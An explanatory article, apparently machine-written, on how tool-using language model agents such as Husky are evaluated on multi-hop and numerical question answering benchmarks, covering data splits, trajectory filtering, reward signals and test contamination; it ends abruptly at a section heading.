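# How tool-using language model agents are evaluated on multi-hop and numerical question answering

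## What the agents do and what the benchmarks ask

Question answering is the task of correctly answering questions written in ordinary language. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers, called gold answers. They mark a system's responses against these gold answers. A language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, can answer many such questions from what it learned in training. It is less reliable on obscure facts and long calculations, and it cannot look anything up on its own. Researchers have therefore connected language models to search engines, code interpreters and specialised mathematical models. An agent is a language model that solves a question in steps and can call such tools between them.

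Most of the benchmarks used to rank these agents are older than the agents and were designed for systems without tools. Anyone who runs an agent on them has to settle many details that the final score does not show. *HUSKY* (Kim, Paranjape et al., 2024) documents these details for each dataset used to test its agent, Husky, which combines open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters each. Husky's scores are now out of date, but few agents are documented as fully.

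### How an agent reaches an answer

One of Husky's test questions is how many square inches larger Texas is than Washington, to the nearest whole number, on a map where one inch represents 100 square miles. (The expected answer treats the inch as a square inch.) The question doesn't give either state's area, so a system has to find both before it can calculate the answer.

Husky's planner, the part of an agent that decides the next step and which tool to call, begins with a search for the area of Texas. A second model turns that step into a search query, Google returns a result, and a third model rewrites the result as a sentence giving the area as 268,597 square miles. The planner then processes the question again with this sentence added, and its next step is a search for the area of Washington, which is 71,362 square miles. The планner's third step is to calculate the difference on the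 map, which it assigns to code. A code-writing model produces a short Python program, and the interpreter prints 1,972 (the unrounded value is (268,597 − 71,362) / 100 = 1,972.35). On the next pass, the planner finds the answer in the record and states it, which ends the loop. The full record of steps, tool calls, outputs and final answer is the agent's trajectory.

*A Survey of Large Language Model Agents for Question Answering* (Yue, 2025) describes the general form of these agents. A memory $M$ initially contains only the question. At step $t$, the planner $\pi$ chooses an action based on the memory, $A_t = \pi(M)$. If the action reaches outside the model, the environment returns an observation $O_t$, and the agent appends both to the memory, $M \leftarrow M \,\|\, (A_t, O_t)$. Otherwise, the model appends its own thought instead.

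Husky keeps less in memory than this suggests. After step $i$, its history is $h_i = h_{i-1} \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, o_i$, which contains the earlier history, the description of the new step and a rewritten output, but not the program or the raw search result. If the rewriting model misreads a search result, later steps cannot check it against the original, and the planner can only search again. Husky stops after ten steps whether or not it has an answer. Such limits are part of the harness, the software around a model that sets its prompts, tool interfaces, step limits, retries and stopping rules.

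Husky has four tools:

- **Code** runs Python programs that a fine-tuned coding model writes.
- **Math** is a model specialised in mathematics, which writes out a solution in words and symbols with no program behind it.
- **Search** sends a query to Google and takes the text of the answer box, or failing that the title and snippet of the top result. Husky never opens a web page.
- **Commonsense** is a general language model that does the rest, such as comparing two dates or reading a value from a table.

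Only code and search use anything outside a language model. "Tool" is therefore a loose term, and two agents with "four tools" each may have little in common.

### Questions that join several facts

Answering a multi-hop question requires combining two or more separately found facts. To build *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and had them write questions that need both. One question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as the singer Andrew Wood, and another paragraph connects Wood to Malfunkshun, the answer. In the standard setting, a system receives ten paragraphs, the two that the worker saw and eight similar ones as distractors. In the "full wiki" setting, it must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia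 articles.

In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA by filling templates with linked facts from Wikidata, a database of statements about people, places and works. For example, "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" combines the facts that Lincoln's mother was Nancy Hanks Lincoln and that her father was James Hanks. The question does not name Lincoln's mother, so the system has to work out that it needs to identify her.

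A system can answer a two-hop question correctly without making both hops. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) cite a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Only one person in the supplied paragraphs is known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the answer without identifying Kurt Vonnegut as the author. This shortcut depends on the paragraphs as much as on the question. An agent that searches the open web will find many satirical novelists, so it probably does need to identify Vonnegut first.

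Trivedi and colleagues put the problem in terms of probability. If a model gets each hop right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it answers a $k$-hop question by working through every hop with probability at most $p^k$, which is about 0.66 for $p = 0.9$ and four hops. A model that skips to the last hop succeeds with some probability $r$ that does not shrink as the number of hops grows. A sound multi-hop benchmark needs $r < p^k$.

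MuSiQue builds multi-hop questions by chaining single-hop questions from five existing datasets. It discards a pair if trained models can still answer the second question when the first question's answer is blanked out of it. Only 26.5% of the second questions survived. One resulting question is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Giles died in Belfast, which is in Northern Ireland, where the currency is the pound sterling. The questions have two to four hops, and each comes with twenty paragraphs.

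Bamboogle is far smaller, with 125 two-hop questions written by hand. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as hard for an ordinary search engine to answer directly, although Wikipedia contains the evidence for every one.

StrategyQA questions don't state the steps needed to answer them. To answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", an agent needs to know when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, then compare the dates. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected 2,780 yes-or-no questions of this kind in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* Random guessing gets about half of them right, so 60% on StrategyQA is a much weaker result than 60% on MuSiQue.

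### Calculation, tables and passages

The answer to a numerical question is a number that the system must calculate or count. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH consists of high-school competition problems. One MATH problem gives two points on a line in space, (2, 2, 1) and (5, 1, −2), and asks for the z-coordinate of the point on that line whose x-coordinate is 4. The answer is −1. The problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so the system does not need a search engine.

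In other numerical benchmarks, the numbers are in a document. TabMWP has word problems about tables, while FinQA and TAT-QA combine tables with text from financial reports. A FinQA question about an airline's report asks what percentage of its total reorganisation items in 2013 came from a labour-related claim. The table lists $1,733 million for the claim and $2,655 million for the total, so the answer is about 65.27%. The division is easy, and most of the difficulty is in finding the two figures in a page of dense accounting text.

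DROP tests reading combined with counting, comparison and arithmetic. One question is "How many field goals did Robbie Gould make in the 4th quarter?", and a reader who has the report of the American football game in question can count three. Without the report, the question has no single correct answer, so Kim and colleagues rewrote the DROP questions they used. IIRC passages leave out some of the information needed to answer the questions. For example, a biography of the violinist Fredell Lack gives her birthplace as Tulsa, and the question is about that city's population, which the biography does not mention.

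The table gives the size of the whole dataset if its creators reported it in their paper, and otherwise the number of questions in Husky's evaluation. Kim and colleagues list only four counts for five complete test sets. If the counts are in the same order as the test sets, 1,133 is the count for FinQA and the count for TAT-QA is missing.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer | Originally supplied with the question |
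|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 112,779 | Short text or yes/no | Ten paragraphs; none in the full-wiki setting |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 192,606 | Short text or yes/no | Ten paragraphs |
| MuSiQue | 24,814 answerable | Short text | Twenty paragraphs |
| Bamboogle | 125 | Short text | Nothing |
| StrategyQA | 2,780 | Yes/no | Nothing |
| GSM8K | 1,319 in Husky's test | Number | Nothing |
| MATH | 5,000 in Husky's test | Number or expression | Nothing |
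| TabMWP | 1,000 in Husky's test | Number or short text | Table |
| FinQA | 1,133 in Husky's test | Mostly a number | Report text and table |
| TAT-QA | Count missing | Number or short text | Report text and table |
| DROP | 200 in Husky's test, rewritten | Number or short text | Passage |
| IIRC | 200 in Husky's test, rewritten | Number or short text | Passage with gaps |
| HuskyQA | 292 in Husky's test | Number | Nothing |

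The last column marks Yue's distinction between closed-domain questions, which a system answers from a given document, and open-domain questions, for which it may use any source. Agents blur this distinction. For example, Husky receives the report and table with each FinQA question, but it gets HotpotQA questions without their ten paragraphs and has to use Google.

### A benchmark that needs more than one tool

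An agent can solve most MATH problems without searching and most HotpotQA questions without calculating. Kim and colleagues concluded that such datasets are weak tests of whether an agent can coordinate several tools, so they built HuskyQA. It consists of mixed-tool questions, which require an agent to find missing facts and calculate with them, as the Texas question does.

The dataset started from 40 narrow topics, such as the areas of states, the revenues of companies and the melting points of solids. For each topic, GPT-3.5 wrote ten factual questions with numerical answers. The answers came from Google, and a model turned each question and answer into a statement, for example that Texas covers 268,597 square miles. The ten statements on each topic form 45 pairs. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote a middle-school or high-school math problem that uses both numbers without revealing either. This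 gave 1,800 candidate problems across the 40 topics.

Kim and colleagues divided the HuskyQA questions by topic, so that an agent trained on them is tested on new topics. They report 1,350 training questions and 450 test questions, but the eight test topics they name would yield only 360; 450 would require ten. Human annotators then checked the 450 for soundness, worked out the correct answers and kept 292, discarding more than a third. The training questions were not checked this way and presumably contain a similar share of faulty ones.

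Even when a question is sound, the answer depends on which figures the search returns. In the Texas question, using a source that lists Washington's area as 16 square miles (about 0.02%) smaller would change the correctly rounded answer from 1,972 to 1,973.

### Training, development and test splits

Most of these datasets are divided into fixed parts, called splits, for different uses. Developers adjust a model's parameters on the training split, then compare versions and choose settings on the development, or validation, split. They measure the final score on the test split. That score is reliable only if nobody has used the test questions for anything else, since a model previously exposed to a question may repeat the answer.

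HotpotQA has 90,564 training questions, 7,405 development questions and two test sets of 7,405 questions each, one for each setting. Yang and colleagues assigned questions to the training split if they needed only one paragraph or if the team's own models answered them with confidence, then drew the development and test questions from the rest. Ho and colleagues likewise set aside the questions that a single-hop model got wrong to use in development and testing. Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue so that no training question shares a single-hop question, an intermediate or final answer, or a supporting paragraph with a development or test question.

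HotpotQA's test answers are not public. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) explains that a research group has to submit its model to a public leaderboard to get a test score. Many groups prefer to test on the development split, whose answers are public. *Explainable Multi-hop Question Generation* (2024) used the development splits of both HotpotQA and MuSiQue for testing and made a new development set from training questions. "Test" in a results table can therefore mean the development split.

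### The same questions in 2026

Papers that train search agents still report results on the same multi-hop sets. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, to train agents of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tested the agents with Google search on 200 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue and on all of Bamboogle. As judged by a language model, the largest agent got 78.6% right on Bamboogle and 77.3% on 2WikiMultihopQA, but only 31.6% on MuSiQue. The old sets still leave room for improvement, at least for models of this size. Frontier systems can be tested on harder browsing benchmarks, such as BrowseComp-Plus.

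Papers use the names "MuSiQue" and "HotpotQA" for quite different tests, even within one year. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) evaluates on all 2,417 answerable development questions of MuSiQue and supplies the paragraphs. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes a system that retrieves its own evidence for MuSiQue by keyword search. The system also uses the number of hops given in each question's dataset identifier to plan, information that a real user's question would not include. *KGCaRe* (2026) reports HotpotQA results on 500 of the 7,405 development questions.

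Comparing HotpotQA scores across papers can mislead. Trivedi and colleagues reported a token F1 (word overlap with the gold answer, out of 100) of 78.4 for a reading model in 2021. Kim and colleagues reported at most 49.0 for Husky in 2024, and Liu and colleagues reported 59.1 for their largest agent in 2026. The lower scores don't show that the field went backwards, because the systems were tested under different conditions. The 2021 model had trained on HotpotQA's full training set and read ten paragraphs that included the two it needed. Husky had never trained on HotpotQA, and both agents had to find their evidence through Google.

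An agent's score depends on which splits supply its training and test questions, how each question is worded once its passage is removed, how the final answer is extracted and graded, and which tools the agent may call.

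## Which questions are used for training and which for testing

Kim and colleagues report Husky's scores on GSM8K, HotpotQA and HuskyQA, but the three scores support different claims. They trained Husky on GSM8K's training split, so its GSM8K score measures how well it answers new questions of a familiar kind. They used no HotpotQA questions in training, so a good score on this held-out dataset is evidence that Husky's abilities carry over to questions from another source. The HuskyQA score measures transfer to new topics within a familiar form of question, because they trained Husky on some of the dataset's topics and tested it on others.

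"Evaluated on" can mean any of these, and the word "held-out" doesn't always make clear which. Liu and colleagues tested their search agents on "fixed held-out test splits" of HotpotQA and three other benchmarks, meaning that the test questions were not in the training data. Other HotpotQA questions may have been, because the training questions came from collections assembled for earlier agents, and the paper does not list the benchmarks used to build those collections.

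A held-out dataset can also be closely related to a training set. In *Agent LUMOS*, Yin, Brahman and colleagues (2023) trained an agent, Lumos, on three sets of mathematical problems and held out a fourth, SVAMP. The better of two 7-billion-parameter versions solved 65.5% of the SVAMP problems. However, those problems are altered versions of problems from ASDiv, one of the three training sets. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Lumos would do on arithmetic problems from an unrelated source.

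### Husky's training and test sets

The table shows how Kim and colleagues used each dataset. The middle columns show the number of trajectories they kept for training and the number they generated.

| Dataset | Trajectories kept | Trajectories generated | Share kept | Questions in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7,436 | 7,500 | 99% | 1,319 |
| MATH | 6,338 | 7,475 | 85% | 5,000 |
| TabMWP | 2,550 | 3,000 | 85% | 1,000 |
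| FinQA | 4,568 | 6,203 | 74% | 1,133 |
| StrategyQA | 1,279 | 1,603 | 80% | 300 |
| DROP (rewritten) | 2,932 | 6,330 | 46% | 200 |
| IIRC (rewritten) | 3,067 | 6,000 | 51% | 200 |
| HuskyQA (divided by topic) | 1,350 | 1,350 | 100% | 292 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 2,840 | 6,000 | 47% | None |
| MuSiQue | 2,777 | 6,000 | 46% | None |
| HotpotQA | None | None | – | 1,000 |
| Bamboogle | None | None | – | 125 |
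| TAT-QA | None | None | – | Full test split |
| MathQA | None | None | – | 2,074 |
| Google DeepMind Mathematics | None | None | – | 3,728 |
| MultimodalQA | None | None | – | 362 |

ComplexWebQuestions contains multi-hop questions for web search. MathQA has word problems on subjects such as geometry and physics, and Google DeepMind Mathematics has exercises in algebra, calculus and number theory. The MultimodalQA questions in Husky's test require both text and a table.

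Husky was not trained on HotpotQA, but it was trained on 5,617 trajectories from MuSiQue and ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions also require linking several facts. Kim and colleagues trained a second planner on the knowledge questions alone, without the mathematics and tables. It scored 34.1% on HotpotQA, slightly better than the 32.7% of the planner trained on everything. Any preparation Husky's planner had for HotpotQA therefore probably came from these similar question sets.

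Dividing HuskyQA by topic separates the training and test questions only to the extent that the topics differ. If one topic were melting points and another boiling points, the second would test little that was new for an agent trained on the first. All HuskyQA questions also have the same construction. Husky scored 20.9% on the test topics, against 9.6% for Lumos, which had not been trained on questions of this form. Some of Husky's lead probably comes from training on that form.

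### From training questions to agent data

A training split doesn't contain the searches, programs and decisions that an agent has to learn, so Kim and colleagues obtained them from a January 2024 version of GPT-4. It served as the teacher, a stronger model whose output a smaller one learns to imitate.

One of the rewritten DROP questions asks how many yards longer Marcedes Lewis's longest touchdown was than his shortest in one game between the Dallas Cowboys and the Jaguars. GPT-4 received the question with instructions and a few worked examples. It wrote a first step and a search query for the date of the game, then paused while the search ran. It restated the result as a sentence and searched for the scoring record, which listed touchdowns of 42 and 9 yards. In the third step, it wrote a short program that subtracted 9 from 42 and printed 33.

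Kim and colleagues then discarded every trajectory whose final answer did not match the gold answer. They cut the remaining trajectories into training examples for Husky's separate models. For each step, the planner's example has the question and the history so far as input and the next step and its tool as output. In the touchdown trajectory, the two searches also become examples for the model that writes queries, and the subtraction becomes an example for the model that writes code. The 51,461 attempts produced 35,137 usable trajectories and 111,330 planner examples.

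This filter favours easy questions. It kept nearly every GSM8K trajectory but fewer than half of those from DROP, MuSiQue and ComplexWebQuestions. Suppose a teacher gets each hop right with probability 0.7, and a training set has equal numbers of two-hop and four-hop questions. The teacher answers 49% of the two-hop questions correctly but only 24% of the four-hop ones, so about two thirds of the trajectories kept are for two-hop questions. Trajectories in which the first search fails are also more likely to end in a wrong answer, so the student is trained on fewer examples of recovering from a failed search.

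The teacher's answer may not match the gold answer because the question is hard, but also because the teacher worded a correct answer differently, the search engine returned the wrong page, or the gold answer is wrong. The published counts don't separate these causes, so the 46% for DROP doesn't measure difficulty alone. Removing faulty questions does improve the training data.

The filter also lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which is most likely with yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 got 324 of the 1,603 StrategyQA questions wrong. If its failed attempts end in "yes" or "no" at random, about another 324 would have reached the right answer by luck, or about a quarter of the 1,279 trajectories that Husky trained on. The filter removed none of HuskyQA's 1,350 training trajectories, presumably because the training labels came from an automatic process and there was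 no independent answer to check them against.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Single LLM, Multiple Roles*, used a similar filter to train a question answering system, RoleRAG, in which one language model performs six jobs such as splitting up the question and summarising what a search returns. There were no reference outputs for the separate jobs, so they judged all of them by the final answer. If $A$ is the teacher's answer and $\hat{A}$ the gold answer, they kept the data when

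$$g(A, \hat{A}) > \alpha,$$

where $g$ is a score such as exact match or token F1 and $\alpha$ is a fixed threshold. With token F1 and a low threshold, a partly correct answer is enough.

Yin and colleagues avoided most of this selection by having GPT-4 convert the solution steps that came with each dataset into plans and tool calls, rather than asking it to solve the training questions. They discarded only defective conversions, such as those with unmatched brackets or excessive length, and kept 19,048 of 19,409 planning examples for question answering. Most of these came from MuSiQue, where Husky's filter removed more than half of the trajectories. This method keeps hard questions in the data but works only for datasets that include written solutions.

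### Gold answers as rewards

In reinforcement learning, the gold answers to the training questions determine the reward. Liu and colleagues first trained their agents to imitate about 16,000 examples of search, then used 2,000 more questions for reinforcement learning. The agent made eight attempts at each question. The basic reward for an attempt was the token F1 of its final answer against the gold answer, or −1 if the output broke the required format.

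The standard algorithm in this work, group relative policy optimization, compares attempts at the same question. Attempt $i$ receives an advantage proportional to

$$R_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j,$$

where $R_i$ is its reward. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the question.

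For the 8-billion-parameter agent, about 41% of the groups gave no signal under the basic reward because all eight attempts got the same score. All eight were fully correct in 23.5% of the groups, completely wrong in 14.3%, and equally partially correct in 2.9%. Reinforcement learning therefore filters the training questions too, but it drops both the easiest and the hardest, whereas a teacher's filter keeps questions that are too easy to teach much. The selection also changes as the agent improves, since it may start to sometimes get right a question it always failed before.

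Liu and colleagues added a smaller reward for good search behaviour, such as precise queries, and used another language model to judge it. This reduced the share of groups that gave no training signal to 23.4%. The share of groups where every attempt was wrong had the largest relative drop, from 14.3% to 5.6%. The hard questions then contributed to training again, but the model learned only how to search better from them, since none of the attempts had found the answer.

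### When the official test answers are not public

Kim and colleagues write that their 1,000 HotpotQA questions come from the test split, while Yin and colleagues refer only to the "evaluation set". Both teams almost certainly used the development split, because HotpotQA's test answers are not public and an outside team cannot score a random sample of 1,000 test questions without them.

DROP's creators also withheld their test answers, so Husky's 200 DROP questions probably come from DROP's development split. StrategyQA has no official development split. Geva and colleagues published answers for 2,290 training questions and withheld them for the other 490. Kim and colleagues generated trajectories for 1,603 StrategyQA questions, exactly 70% of 2,290, so Husky's training questions and its 300 "test" questions most likely both came from the public training split, divided 70 to 30.

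With such unofficial splits, when one team tests another team's agent, some test questions may have been in that agent's training data. Lumos was trained on 1,777 StrategyQA questions, and its developers may have split the public questions differently from Husky's, so some of Husky's test questions could have been in Lumos's training data. Kim and colleagues report StrategyQA scores of 66.3% for Lumos and 70.0% for Husky, and any overlap would have raised Lumos's score.

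Testing an agent on development questions does no harm in itself. In HotpotQA, the development questions come from the same pool of harder questions as the official test. Zhu and colleagues say they use the development set wherever no test set is available. The score is inflated when developers also use those questions to choose between versions of their agent, because part of the winning version's lead comes from luck on those questions.

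Reporting the best score among several versions of an agent inflates the result more when there are more versions or fewer questions. Suppose developers try ten versions, each with a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. If the versions succeed independently of each other, the best score will average about 55% on 200 questions and about 51% on HotpotQA's full development split of 7,405. Real versions of an agent tend to succeed on the same questions, so the effect is usually smaller. Developers can avoid this inflation by fixing every setting in advance or by choosing settings on different questions, such as a set-aside part of the training split.

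Papers rarely include enough information to rule out that settings were chosen using the test questions. Liu and colleagues tried four weights for their additional reward, and 0.1, the value used in their main experiments, performed best. They do not mention a separate development set. If they picked 0.1 because of these results, their main scores are slightly too high. Their main conclusion would still hold, since all four weights performed better than leaving out the additional reward.

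Kim and colleagues compared candidate models for Husky's tools on the same datasets they report results on. Two candidates for the code tool scored 20.83% and 20.74% on FinQA, a difference of one question in 1,133, so choosing between them on that result would have been a matter of luck. For the mathematics tool, the chosen model scored 77.9% on GSM8K and the next best scored 67.7%, a gap far too large to be explained by selection.

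### Merged splits and different subsets

Kim and colleagues tested Husky on the combined training and test splits of Google DeepMind Mathematics. They did the same for the probability questions in MathQA because the test split had too few of them. The extra questions make the scores more precise, and using them is legitimate because they trained none of Husky's models on either dataset. This assumes that no part of the system was trained on the questions earlier, which is uncertain for Husky's mathematics tool because it started from a model that had already been trained extensively elsewhere. Scores on the merged sets are not comparable with published scores on the test split alone, and the merged sets cannot fairly test an agent trained on the training split.

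Running an agent on thousands of questions takes time, and each search often costs money, so many researchers use a subset. *OptiSet* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that selects passages for another model to read, using 500 HotpotQA questions "for efficiency". The table compares the HotpotQA tests in five papers.

| Paper | HotpotQA questions in test | Description of their source | Trained on HotpotQA |
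|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 200 | Fixed held-out test split | Not stated |
| Jiang and colleagues | 500 | Subset | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | 1,000 | Test split | No |
| Yin and colleagues | 1,000, sampled three times | Evaluation set | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | 7,405, if they used the whole development split | Test set, or development set if unavailable | Yes |

Small subsets give less precise scores, and scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the samples differ. Within their own paper, Kim and colleagues ran every agent on the same 1,000 questions, so an unusually easy sample would have raised every agent's score. They say that they follow Yin and colleagues in using 1,000 random questions, but they drew a single new sample, whereas Yin and colleagues drew three and averaged the results. Liu and colleagues reused a fixed set of 200 questions from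 two earlier projects, which makes their scores easier to compare with those projects' scores but harder to compare with other papers' scores.

### Did training on HotpotQA give FireAct an advantage?

FireAct, a 2023 agent, learned to use search by training on HotpotQA trajectories. Kim and colleagues compared it with Husky on their 1,000 HotpotQA questions. FireAct got 27.7% right by exact match and Husky got 32.7%, although Husky had never trained on HotpotQA. Both planners started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

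FireAct was trained on this dataset, which can only have helped it, so Husky's lead is more impressive than it looks. Husky had this advantage on several other datasets. The table gives accuracy or exact match in percent, depending on the dataset, for the 7-billion-parameter version of Husky.

| Dataset | Agent that trained on it | Husky | FireAct | Husky's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | FireAct | 32.7 | 27.7 | 5.0 |
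| GSM8K | Husky | 77.9 | 56.1 | 21.8 |
| MATH | Husky | 40.9 | 19.7 | 21.2 |
| TabMWP | Husky | 77.6 | 29.2 | 48.4 |
| FinQA | Husky | 20.8 | 8.2 | 12.6 |
| StrategyQA | Husky | 70.0 | 63.0 | 7.0 |
| Bamboogle | Neither | 54.4 | 36.8 | 17.6 |
| Google DeepMind Mathematics | Neither | 58.2 | 29.6 | 28.6 |
| MathQA | Neither | 49.1 | 22.6 | 26.5 |
| TAT-QA | Neither | 42.2 | 12.7 | 29.5 |
| MultimodalQA | Neither | 46.7 | 44.2 | 2.5 |

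Husky's lead over FireAct averages 22 points on the five datasets Husky trained on and 21 points on the five that were new to both agents. If the lead depended mainly on having seen a particular dataset, it should be much smaller on the new ones. Experience with the type of task probably matters more. Husky was trained on thousands of mathematical and tabular problems, while FireAct was built for knowledge questions. The results on GSM8K and TabMWP therefore compare a general-purpose agent with one built for a different type of task, so they are poor evidence about which agent has the better design.

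HotpotQA and Bamboogle are the two knowledge benchmarks that Husky never trained on, so they allow a rough estimate of how much FireAct gained from training on HotpotQA. Husky leads FireAct by 17.6 points on Bamboogle but by only 5 on HotpotQA. Lumos, which also trained on neither, is 15.2 points ahead of FireAct on Bamboogle and 0.9 behind on HotpotQA in these tests. FireAct beats ReAct, a prompted agent with no training on trajectories, by 3.3 points on HotpotQA and loses to it by 0.8, a single question, on Bamboogle. All three comparisons suggest that FireAct gained something specific to HotpotQA, but the estimates range from a few points to more than ten, and Bamboogle's 125 questions are too few to narrow that range.

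Training on a dataset does not always improve results on it more than on other datasets. Jiang and colleagues trained their passage selector only on HotpotQA. Their method then scored higher than its untrained version by 0.6 points on HotpotQA, 3.2 on Bamboogle and 3.0 on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. This may be because the selector only picks passages and another model writes the answer, so the selector cannot learn how HotpotQA answers are usually phrased.

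Yin and colleagues also report that Lumos beat FireAct on HotpotQA without training on it, by 29.4% to 26.2%. But Lumos had its sub-questions answered by GPT-3.5, a much stronger model than the Llama 2 used for FireAct. When Lumos used Llama 2 as well, it scored 23.5%. FireAct, which had trained on HotpotQA, was therefore ahead when the models were similar, so the reported win does not support the claim that Lumos had overcome the disadvantage of not training on the dataset.

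Researchers can remove differences in training data by retraining the competing systems. Zhu and colleagues trained two competing systems on the same data as RoleRAG. Most of their other baselines rely on prompts alone and had no such training, so those comparisons don't separate the effect of RoleRAG's design from the effect of its training.

Husky's comparison with GPT-4 has a similar imbalance. Husky scored 26.0% on the rewritten DROP questions and 33.0% on IIRC, while GPT-4 scored 22.0% and 28.0%. However, Husky had trained on about 3,000 trajectories from each dataset and could search the web, while GPT-4 had to answer without tools. The same version of GPT-4 had written those trajectories, and with tools and worked examples it reached the gold answer on 46% of the DROP training questions and 51% of the IIRC ones. The training questions differed from the test questions, and the marking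 may have been more lenient, but GPT-4 would probably have outscored Husky if both had used the same tools.

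## What models and tools may already know

Kim and colleagues could keep HotpotQA out of Husky's training, but they couldn't control what its component models had already learned. Meta had trained the planner's base model, Llama 2, on a huge amount of text, and another team had trained the mathematics tool's base model, DeepSeekMath, on mathematics problems. Husky also queries a search engine during the test, which may index pages quoting the test questions.

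Contamination is the exposure of a model or tool to test questions or answers before or during the test. It can happen when the base model is pretrained, when a specialist model used as a tool is trained, or when the agent runs a live search. Separating the agent's own training data from the test data does not prevent any of these.

### Test questions in pretraining data

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. The web also contains benchmarks, which their creators publish on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face (a host for datasets and models) and other people quote in papers and forum posts.

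Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* counts how many benchmark questions appear in large public text collections. In six 2025 crawls by Common Crawl, whose web archives many developers use to train models, the share of GSM8K questions found ranged from 0.7% to 74.2%, and the crawls with these two extremes were listed consecutively. For MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, the share ranged from 0.6% to 8.2%. A model's training data may therefore have included most GSM8K questions or almost none, depending on which crawls its developers used and how they filtered them. A page that contains a question may not contain its answer.

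Most developers do not publish their training text, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's output. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the beginning of each MATH-500 problem. One problem asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the first 40% of the text, which doesn't mention 2²⁴, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B completed the problem word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed it as a different problem.

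When Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Skill at guessing how problems end probably doesn't explain Qwen's results, because it completed none of the 100 problems in a version of LiveMathBench released after the model and answered only 2% of them. Similarly, it completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and none from 2025. However, it completed only 0.4% of the problems in MinervaMath, which dates from 2022, so age alone doesn't lead to memorisation.

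This test shows that a model has seen the problems, but it does not measure how much that raised the model's score, since the model may also be able to solve the problems it can recite. Wu and colleagues looked for an effect on scores by studying reinforcement learning with random rewards, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but did not help Llama. When they repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. They concluded that random rewards had led Qwen to recall memorised answers, although they attributed part of the gain to the model getting used to the answer format.

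The evidence for recall is good but not conclusive, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics and the new problems used a graded reward instead of a right-or-wrong one. Even so, a team that tested a new training method only with Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 could easily have credited the method with gains it did not cause.

If a model's training text is public, researchers can check directly whether it includes the material being tested. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models with an open training corpus, in *LUMOS* (unrelated to the agent Lumos). The 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered 80% to 83% of multiple-choice questions based on text in the corpus, but only about 44% of questions about later events. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because they had removed every later question that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly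 even once in eleven attempts. OLMo 2's training data also included GSM8K's training split, so GSM8K is not a held-out dataset for any agent built on OLMo 2, even if the agent's developers never used it.

### Near-copies in the training split

Removing exact test questions from the training data is not enough if near-copies remain. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) studied Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, whose official splits share no identical questions. For each of 1,000 test questions per dataset, annotators looked through up to 50 training questions with similar answers. Depending on the dataset, 27.5% to 33.6% of these test questions had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training split. For example, one test question asks who "plays" Max's voice in *A Goofy Movie*, and a training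 question asks who "does" it. In the full test sets, 57.9% to 71.7% of questions had an answer that also appeared in the training split.

The table shows exact-match scores on Natural Questions, in percent. BART is a language model trained on the question-answer pairs. The second system finds the most similar training question and copies its answer. Fusion-in-Decoder reads 100 retrieved passages.

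| System | All questions | Question repeated from training | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, without documents | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying from the nearest question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

BART's overall score may not reflect even modest knowledge of the world, since a system that can only copy answers from the training data does just as well. Another reason for the drop across the columns is that common answers, such as countries, are rarer among the questions with new answers, which makes those questions harder. These systems are old, but the problem remains because a base model that has read a dataset's training split can benefit from its overlap with the test split without having seen any test questions. MuSiQue is better protected because it was built to keep the same facts and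 answers from appearing in different splits.

### A specialist model as a tool

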